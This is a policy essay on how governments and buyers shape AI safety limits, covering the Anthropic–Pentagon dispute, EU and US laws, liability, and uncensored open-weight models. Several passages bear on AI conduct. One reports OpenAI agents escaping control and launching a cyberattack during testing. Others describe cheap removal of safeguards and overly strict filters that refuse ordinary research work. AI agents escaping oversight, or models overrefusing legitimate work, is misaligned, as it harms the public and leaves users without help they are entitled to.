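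Anthropic said Claude wasn't reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. It also argued that existing laws weren't written for what AI can do with data about Americans, so a promise to stay within the law was too weak. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer said in court that the government could choose not to buy the model.

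The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a poor one for stopping a contractor from using Claude on civilian work. It's also unclear how Anthropic would have interfered. The company can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before it is deployed. Tests can miss rare behavior, so the worry has some basis, but it applies to every AI developer. The government conceded in the California case that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

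Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower case for the government that doesn't depend on sabotage. He argues that a supplier of essential software creates uncertainty just by reserving control over lawful military uses. This is more convincing than Michael's talk of backdoors, but it doesn't explain why ending the contract would not have been enough.

### Two courts, two laws

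Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under the 2018 law behind one of the designations go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the rest of the case. On March 26 she temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older law.

The D.C. Circuit let the other designation stay in force while it considered the case. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

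| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, which concerns national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product, for example to deny its function |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
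| When Anthropic was due a hearing | Before the penalties | Afterward was soon enough |
| Result | Lin set aside the designation and blocked the wider bans | The designation stands, by 2 votes to 1 |

The difference between the two laws explains part of the disagreement. In the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas stressed that Anthropic's built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users more than once. He found that the company's good intentions made no difference under the 2018 law. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

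Katsas also addressed the point that Anthropic can't alter a deployed model. He wrote that the Pentagon will need new versions and that Anthropic decides how to train them.

The two courts conflict on free speech. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) quotes the majority's timeline, in which Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and the Pentagon kept buying until the company rejected the clause. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon had also tolerated the bans for two years, and acted the day after Amodei's public statement. The timing doesn't show whether the refusal or the criticism prompted the Pentagon to act, because Amodei refused the clause and criticized it in public on the same day. Lin had better evidence in Michael's memo, which lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the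 risk had grown.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the September ruling. In her view, the 2018 law covers deceptive, subversive acts, not a supplier openly enforcing its terms. In *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), CCIA, a trade group for technology companies, shares her concern that the majority treats ordinary license terms as a security threat.

On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. He noted that the full court had reversed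 rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### How customers reacted

The Decoder reports that after OpenAI announced its deal, users pushed the Claude app to first place in Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT. Neither ban restricted anything these users wanted to do with Claude. Their B was small too, so many of them were probably acting on principle, giving E more weight than most buyers do. However, the ranking reflects a surge in downloads and doesn't show how many people kept using the app or paid for it.

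Business customers were more cautious, and more than 100 contacted Anthropic with fears about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year to Anthropic switched to a competing model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. That agency has nothing to do with weapons, so Claude's limits can't have been the reason for the switch.

Amodei (2026) tried to reassure customers on March 5, writing in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and left the vast majority of customers unaffected. Government lawyers later interpreted the designation under the older law in a similarly narrow way, stating that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, and in some cases even to write software for military systems (*Developments in Anthropic Challenges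 to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*). But after the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

Their advice makes sense even if the narrow reading is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a contractor earns $10 million a year from Pentagon work, and Claude is worth $2 million a year more to it than the next best model, with half of that coming from civilian work. Under Hegseth's February announcement, keeping Claude would cost the contractor the $10 million. Under the narrow reading, it could keep Claude for civilian work and gain $1 million a year. But if it costs $1.5 million a year to keep the two kinds of work separate and prove it to auditors, the contractor is better off dropping Claude everywhere.

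### What a dominant buyer can do

When an ordinary customer dislikes a supplier's limits, the supplier loses only that customer's money. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $100 million a year to Anthropic, but the company told the California court that the full set of penalties could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. It expected to lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high because it was asking a judge for help, but even a tenth of $2 billion, the low end of its estimate, would have been at least twice the contract's annual value.

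Most of that loss would have come from other buyers. Lin's order calls Hegseth's announcement a "secondary boycott", and it worked much like the threats to gun shops that planned to sell the Armatix iP1. In both cases, someone who didn't want a product made it riskier to do business with its seller. Gun owners had to persuade thousands of others to join them, while Hegseth needed only a social media post. The federal government had tried the opposite in 2000, when it offered Smith & Wesson gun orders from police in return for accepting limits.

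The label itself also did damage by suggesting to customers and investors that Claude was unsafe, although the dispute was about which uses Anthropic would permit.

Other suppliers also have to consider this risk. Suppose insisting on a limit would lose a developer $100 million a year and carry a one in four chance of a Pentagon penalty costing $2 billion. The expected cost of insisting rises to $600 million. A developer might well give up $100 million for a principle but not $600 million. Henderson similarly argued that whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

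### Anthropic's success despite the dispute

Anthropic sold about $81 billion of stock when it went public on November 19, and its first-day closing price valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the designation less than two months earlier, so investors knew about it when they bought. This is strong evidence that a supplier can afford to refuse a powerful buyer.

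The penalties may still have hurt Anthropic. In September, Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that the designation had already cost it billions of dollars in business. A fast-growing company can lose that much and still be worth far more than before. Lin also blocked the harshest measures within four weeks, so Anthropic's results don't show how it would have fared under the full ban.

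There is even less reason to think the limits caused the success. Almost no business wants to run autonomous weapons or spy on a whole country, so the two bans left Claude just as useful to nearly all its paying customers. But the filters on Claude Fable 5 block biologists and security researchers from doing ordinary work, and limits like those could easily cost Anthropic sales, even if its stand against the Pentagon won it some.

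The quality of the models is a simpler explanation, and the government's behavior supports it. In April, weeks after the designation, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited in Lin's order, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun deploying it. In the buyer's condition, P was so far below zero that parts of the government kept using Anthropic's models while the government's lawyers were calling the company a risk.

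Comparing how Anthropic's revenue and market share changed after February 2026 among defense contractors and among other businesses would be more informative than looking at its stock price. A drop only among contractors would suggest that the Pentagon's pressure was the cause. Faster growth among other businesses could mean that Anthropic's stand attracted them, but it could also be due to a better model released in the same months.

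## Policies that change the choice

Governments can influence almost every part of the buyer's condition, B + S ≥ P + L. A mandate removes the unconstrained rival from the market, a research grant can lower P, and letting professionals bypass a filter lowers L for the people the filter hurts most. Models that people have already downloaded are the hardest for any of these policies to reach.

### Mandates on every seller

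Under a mandate, buyers can't avoid P and L by choosing a different new product. Mandates last when the limit places little burden on users, which is why airbags survived and the 1974 seat belt interlock didn't.

China comes closest to a general mandate on refusals. Under a technical standard it issued in 2024, companies that offer AI services to the public should test their models on two sets of questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set, which includes politically sensitive subjects, and at most 5% of the second, which it ought to answer. The standard's purpose is partly censorship, but the cap on over-refusal is a good idea that other governments could copy, because it limits L. The standard covers services in China but not copies of Chinese models run elsewhere.

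The EU AI Act is mostly about documentation and risk management. The European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) defines a general-purpose model as one trained with more than 10^23 computing operations that can generate language, images or video. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, its developer must:

- keep technical documentation
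- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of the training data

A model is exempt from the first two duties if it has a free and open-source license and its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on use. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must notify the Commission, then assess and reduce the risks, whether or not the weights are open. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, but models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

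So a developer could satisfy the Act partly by training a large open-weight model to refuse dangerous requests, and someone else could then remove the refusals, probably without taking on the developer's duties. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model may count as its provider, particularly if they use more than a third of the original training compute.

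Uncensoring a model takes far fewer than a third of 10^25 operations. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model at a few thousand dollars. If a chip rents for $2 an hour and does 400 trillion useful operations a second, $3,000 buys about 2 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/1,500 of that amount.

The EU's new ban on "nudifiers", tools that undress people in photographs, is closer to a true safety limit. *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that since December 2, 2026, companies have been barred from selling an AI system in the EU without adequate safeguards against making such images. The ban covers realistic intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who hasn't explicitly consented, along with child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million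 or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026).

Almost nobody has a legitimate use for a nudifier, so L is near zero for ordinary users of image generators and the ban gives them no reason to leave. As with Grok, the ban mainly protects people other than the users. But the AI Act generally doesn't apply to people who use AI at home for personal purposes. A separate EU directive requires member states to criminalize sharing nudified images by June 2027.

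American states have started by regulating companion chatbots. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. If an operator knows a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit images. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000. New York has required a suicide-response procedure and similar reminders since November 2025.

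These laws bind small apps as well as Character.AI, so a teenager can't legally escape the limits by switching apps. But the reminder is probably too rare to do much. The average Character.AI user spends two hours a day on the app and could go a whole day without seeing one. The belt reminder that Congress allowed after 1974 was also easy to tolerate, and it barely changed drivers' behavior.

### An example of a rule that misses downloadable models

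Suppose a government makes closed models refuse to write scam messages but exempts open-weight ones. Among the closed models' users are 10,000 people who would sometimes use them for scams. The rule prevents $50 of harm a month for each of these people who stays. Each one who moves to an uncensored model does $100 more harm than before. All of these numbers are invented. The displacement formula gives:

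| Share who leave | Harm prevented | Harm added | Net effect per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450,000 | $100,000 | $350,000 less harm |
| 40% | $300,000 | $400,000 | $100,000 more harm |

The rule stops helping once more than a third of them leave. If a second policy made uncensored models harder to find and install, and this cut the share who leave from 40% to 25%, the two policies together would prevent $125,000 of harm a month. A fairly modest increase in S can therefore make a rule reduce harm when it would otherwise increase it.

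But the people who leave are likely to be the most determined. If each of them did $500 more harm instead of $100, the rule would add $50,000 of harm a month even if only 10% left.

In *Should Guns Be Able to Say No?* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Zaid Al-Ali proposes guns that use AI to recognize and refuse illegal targets. He argues that if a soldier panics and fires at a shadow, and the rifle locks because the shadow is a child, the soldier is very unlikely to draw a pistol and shoot the child deliberately. This is a reason to expect few people to switch to unconstrained products. It seems right for panic and carelessness, but it is less convincing for scams, because a scammer who plans to send thousands of messages has time to install another model.

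### Duties to offer a safer product

New Jersey's 2019 law requires gun shops to offer a smart gun but lets them keep selling ordinary ones. A duty like this ensures that the safer product is for sale and protects shops from a boycott, since customers can't punish one shop for something all of them must do. It doesn't directly change B, S, P or L. The state's list has no approved gun, so there is no evidence yet from the law on whether buyers would choose one.

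No AI law seems to work quite this way. Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act is similar. It requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of their recommendations that isn't based on profiling the user. A similar rule for chatbots could require every companion app to offer a version for teenagers that parents can supervise.

Such a duty would add little for adults, because most mainstream models already refuse some requests, but parents might gain more. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT in September 2025, though no law required them, about a month after the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued the company over his suicide.

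### Liability

Liability makes someone pay for part of E. If users have to pay for the harm they do, a limit that prevents it is worth more to them, so B rises. If the maker of the unconstrained rival has to pay, that product becomes more expensive and P falls. After Carlos Osorio won his case against Ryobi's manufacturer, leaving the brake off a cheap saw could cost its maker damages.

In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which bars most suits against gun makers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. People can still sue over a defective design, but not if the shooting was a deliberate criminal act. So a family can rarely recover damages by arguing that a smart gun would have stopped the thief who shot their son. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously relied on the Act to reject Mexico's suit against Smith & Wesson and other companies.

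Federal law also keeps the Consumer Product Safety Commission from regulating guns. *Technologies of Violence* argues that these two protections shield gun makers from pressures that made cars safer. The best-known gap in the immunity concerns marketing. Families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sued Remington over its advertising, and the company's insurers agreed to pay $73 million in 2022. But a settlement like that gives a company more reason to change its advertisements than to change its guns.

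AI developers have no comparable immunity. On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July cyberattack that its experimental agents launched on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two old and very broad laws, one against unfair business practices and one against public nuisances. California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards and of testing dangerous models in an environment it knew to be flawed. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

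In its suit, California objects that OpenAI leaves out safeguards during experiments. The state acknowledges that OpenAI adds safeguards to the models it releases, and doesn't claim that a product sold to customers should have refused more. A win for California would probably make testing more expensive and careful without much effect on which model customers prefer. It could still matter for later cases, because a court that accepts the nuisance argument against unsafe testing might also accept it against an unsafe release.

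Private lawsuits, like those Character.AI settled, deal more directly with how chatbots treat their users. Another suit followed the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. According to Verfassungsblog, the attacker had used ChatGPT as a confidant while planning the shooting. The suit concerns OpenAI's failure to alert the authorities to the attacker's account.

Suits like the Tumbler Ridge case could expose a closed developer that monitors for misuse to a legal risk that someone who publishes weights avoids, because only a company that can see what its users do can fail to report them. Courts could offset this by also asking whether it was reasonable to release the weights without stronger safeguards.

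Collecting damages is another problem. OpenAI can pay a large judgment, but a hobbyist who posts uncensored models under a pseudonym probably can't. If liability only makes closed models more expensive and more cautious, it raises their P and L and sends some users to uncensored models.

### Government purchasing

A government that buys limited products gives their makers sales, which can lower P for everyone if production gets cheaper with volume. In 2000, the federal government's attempt to steer police orders to Smith & Wesson fell far short of replacing what the company lost in the boycott.

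The Obama administration tried a gentler version in 2016. It planned to write specifications for police smart guns, then ask police agencies to commit voluntarily to developing and buying them. Agencies could use some federal grants to pay for the guns, according to Nextgov's *Agencies unveil plan to encourage development of smart gun technology* (2016). The final specifications appeared that November, a week after the presidential election. They described what police wanted but didn't guarantee manufacturers any sales. Almost ten years later, police purchases of smart guns were still unusual enough that a sheriff's office in rural Texas announced its own.

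In AI, by contrast, the largest federal buyer, the Pentagon, dropped Anthropic for insisting on two limits. Congress has focused more on where models come from. A bipartisan bill from June 2025 would bar federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries, as Baksh and Friedman (2025) report in *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*. In November 2026, the House chairmen proposed barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, according to Smalley.

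The chairmen's main argument is about switching costs. Small American phone companies bought cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment for years after Congress first warned about it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. A model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because developers can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. Acting early would be cheaper, although DoorDash's estimate that it could replace most of its models almost immediately suggests the comparison with phone equipment is somewhat overstated.

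Banning models by country of origin does little to ensure that the remaining ones refuse dangerous requests. Such a ban would allow an American open-weight model with its refusals removed and block a Chinese model that refuses dangerous requests. To reward safety limits, agencies could instead set a minimum refusal rate for dangerous requests and a maximum for harmless ones, as the Chinese standard does, and publish each supplier's results.

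### Grants and prizes

A research grant pays for work that would otherwise raise P, and it can also reduce L if the research makes the product more reliable. The US Justice Department spent at least $12.9 million on smart gun research between 1997 and 2014. *Safe Firearm Storage*, a 2017 report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, lists the recipients.

| Recipient | Years | Grants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
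| New Jersey Institute of Technology | 2004–2014 | $4.0 million | Grip-recognition design, not ready for production |
| Smith & Wesson | 2000–2005 | $3.7 million | Two prototypes |
| FN Manufacturing | 2000–2006 | $3.6 million | Three prototypes |
| Five smaller companies | 2002 | $1.1 million | None ready for production |
| Colt | 1997–2000 | $0.5 million | Two prototypes |

None of the funded designs was ready for production when the grants ended, but the program was small. It averaged about $700,000 a year across nine recipients, while Biofire alone has raised at least $50 million. The grants also did nothing about the threat of a boycott, which could make a finished gun hard to sell.

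The department then tried to hold a contest to test working smart guns. It received 14 entries in 2015 and 2016, of which 12 were only concepts and one was ineligible for another reason. With only one entrant left, it canceled the contest before testing anything. A prize pays only for results, so it suits companies that already have most of the money they need.

A House bill from August 2025 would again offer grants, giving $10 million to three to five small businesses, according to congress.wiki. That is $2 million to $3.3 million each, less than Smith & Wesson received and far less than Biofire needed. But applicants would plan for trial production and sales, which the earlier projects never reached.

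Governments can also subsidize buyers. After World War II, a federal program helped wounded veterans pay for modified cars, which gave carmakers a reason to build them. The sales tax exemption proposed in Massachusetts would save a Biofire buyer about $94, roughly a tenth of the gun's extra cost over an ordinary pistol. A subsidy of a few hundred dollars per gun might persuade some parents to buy one, but it would also go to people who would have bought one anyway.

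Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research in July 2025. In the United States, the House chairmen recommend a national open-weight effort. A September 2026 bill would also promote American models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Public money for open-weight models would make an unconstrained rival better and cheaper if the models' refusals remain as easy to remove as they are now. Some of that money should probably go to research on safeguards that survive modification, though nobody has yet found one that reliably does.

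### Hosts, app stores and payment firms

Governments can raise S by making the unconstrained rival harder to find, install or pay for. After OxyContin was reformulated in 2010, trends in opioid deaths were better where heroin had been scarce, so access to the rival can matter as much as the limit on the safer product.

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has adopted a 48-hour rule too. These laws cover the images rather than the tools that make them, but they make a nudifier less useful to someone who wants to share the images widely.

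They also leave victims to find the images. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that the sites depicted 50 members, 46 of them women, in deepfake pornography or associated them with it. For 22 members, a page with their biography or portrait linked directly to a tool for making such images. For 26, search results still listed pages from sites that had gone offline.

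Shultz and colleagues want search engines to drop every result from a site once authorities have seized it. They also propose requiring app stores, payment firms, hosting companies and domain registrars to check whom they serve. A company that failed to prevent the harm could be liable. Most of the images are on small sites, often abroad, so it makes sense to regulate the larger companies those sites depend on.

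Payment firms can be particularly effective. In May 2025, pressure from payment processors led Civitai, a site where people share image-generation models, to ban models of real people. It still lost card payments that month over its adult content. However, payment firms tend to drop whole categories of customer to avoid trouble, so a vague duty could easily lead them to cut off legal erotica along with the abuse. They also have no leverage over a model that people download for free.

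Policies on uncensored language models may work best if they target the services that make installation easy. 10a Labs found that 43% of the applications built on uncensored models mention Ollama, a program that installs a model with one command. Only 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. If Ollama stopped listing uncensored models, a determined user would be delayed by perhaps an hour, but someone acting on impulse might give up.

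Hosts would need to remove uncensored models individually rather than delete whole accounts. One of the three accounts responsible for half of all the copies has posted more than 26,000 models, of which 364 are uncensored, so deleting it would also remove many harmless models. A host that used an AI classifier to find uncensored models, as 10a Labs did, should let people appeal removals.

App stores could also help with age limits. From January 2027, California will require operating systems and app stores to tell apps which age group a user belongs to. The signal depends on the age a parent or user enters when setting up the device, so some teenagers will get around it. But it would help a company like Character.AI, which now has to estimate ages itself.

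### Verified access and other ways to cut lost use

Verified access lets people who prove a legitimate need use a model with fewer limits, which lowers L where it is highest. SawStop similarly lets users switch off the brake to cut wet wood, although without an identity check.

AI companies have started doing this voluntarily. OpenAI introduced an identity check for security professionals in February 2026, and Anthropic opened applications for a similar program that April.

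The security tester from the section on open-weight models uses a closed model that refuses 41% of her requests, and she sends those to an uncensored model. Together, the two models are worth $836 a month to her. If verification reduced refusals to 5%, they would be worth $980, a gain of $144,000 a month across 1,000 such testers. If the program mistakenly approved one criminal, it would still be worthwhile unless that person did more than $144,000 of extra harm a month. Few scammers would, but someone who shut down a hospital's network could do that much damage in an afternoon. Developers should therefore vet users more carefully before giving them access to more dangerous abilities, and keep monitoring accounts after approving them.

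Better judgment by the model helps people who never apply, including students who can't prove a professional need and patients with questions about a rare disease. A cap on over-refusal would push developers to improve that judgment. Compliance would need to be measured with an independent set of questions that changes often, or companies would train their models to pass the test while still refusing too many other questions.

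### Objections

Small developers may not be able to afford compliance. The federal office for small businesses raised a similar concern about the table saw rule. AI laws partly address this problem with size thresholds. The EU's threshold for systemic-risk duties is 10^25 operations, which cost about $14 million at the chip price used above, so a start-up with a small budget will rarely face those duties. California's law on the most advanced models reserves most of its duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

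Size is a poor guide to danger. The companion apps that recruited teenagers from Character.AI were tiny, and small uncensored models can write scam emails. It seems reasonable to spare small developers the paperwork but still hold them to easily obeyed bans, such as the one on nudifiers.

Researchers worry about losing access to models. People who study how models fail often need to see the weights or turn off refusals, and a company that decides which researchers are legitimate could turn away its critics. The EU already has a partial solution for social media, where national regulators vet researchers and the largest platforms must then give them data. Regulators could do the same for AI models. That would work less well for researchers without a university affiliation, and open weights are still the simplest way for them to check a developer's claims.

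In the United States, a law that makes a model refuse lawful requests may violate the First Amendment. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that would have made app stores verify every user's age. But that June the Supreme Court had upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites, and in May a judge in Florida had declined, at an early stage of the case over Sewell Setzer's death, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Narrow laws about minors or images of real people therefore have a decent chance of surviving, though a law against offensive jokes would not. Limits that a company chooses for itself don't raise this problem, because the First Amendment restricts only the government.

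The Second Amendment poses a similar obstacle to gun safety mandates. *Technologies of Violence* warns that the Supreme Court's focus on historical gun laws could restrict mandates for new safety technology, while some courts readily protect new and more powerful weapons.

Finally, national laws are hard to enforce against a foreign website or an anonymous developer. This is a strong objection to relying on a mandate alone, and the example above shows how a rule with a large gap can do net harm. The objection is weaker against duties on intermediaries, because a nudifier run from abroad still needs a search engine to send it visitors and usually a card company to collect their money. Duties on search engines and card companies would not stop a skilled person who runs a model on their own computer, so governments also need to punish the fraud or abuse itself.
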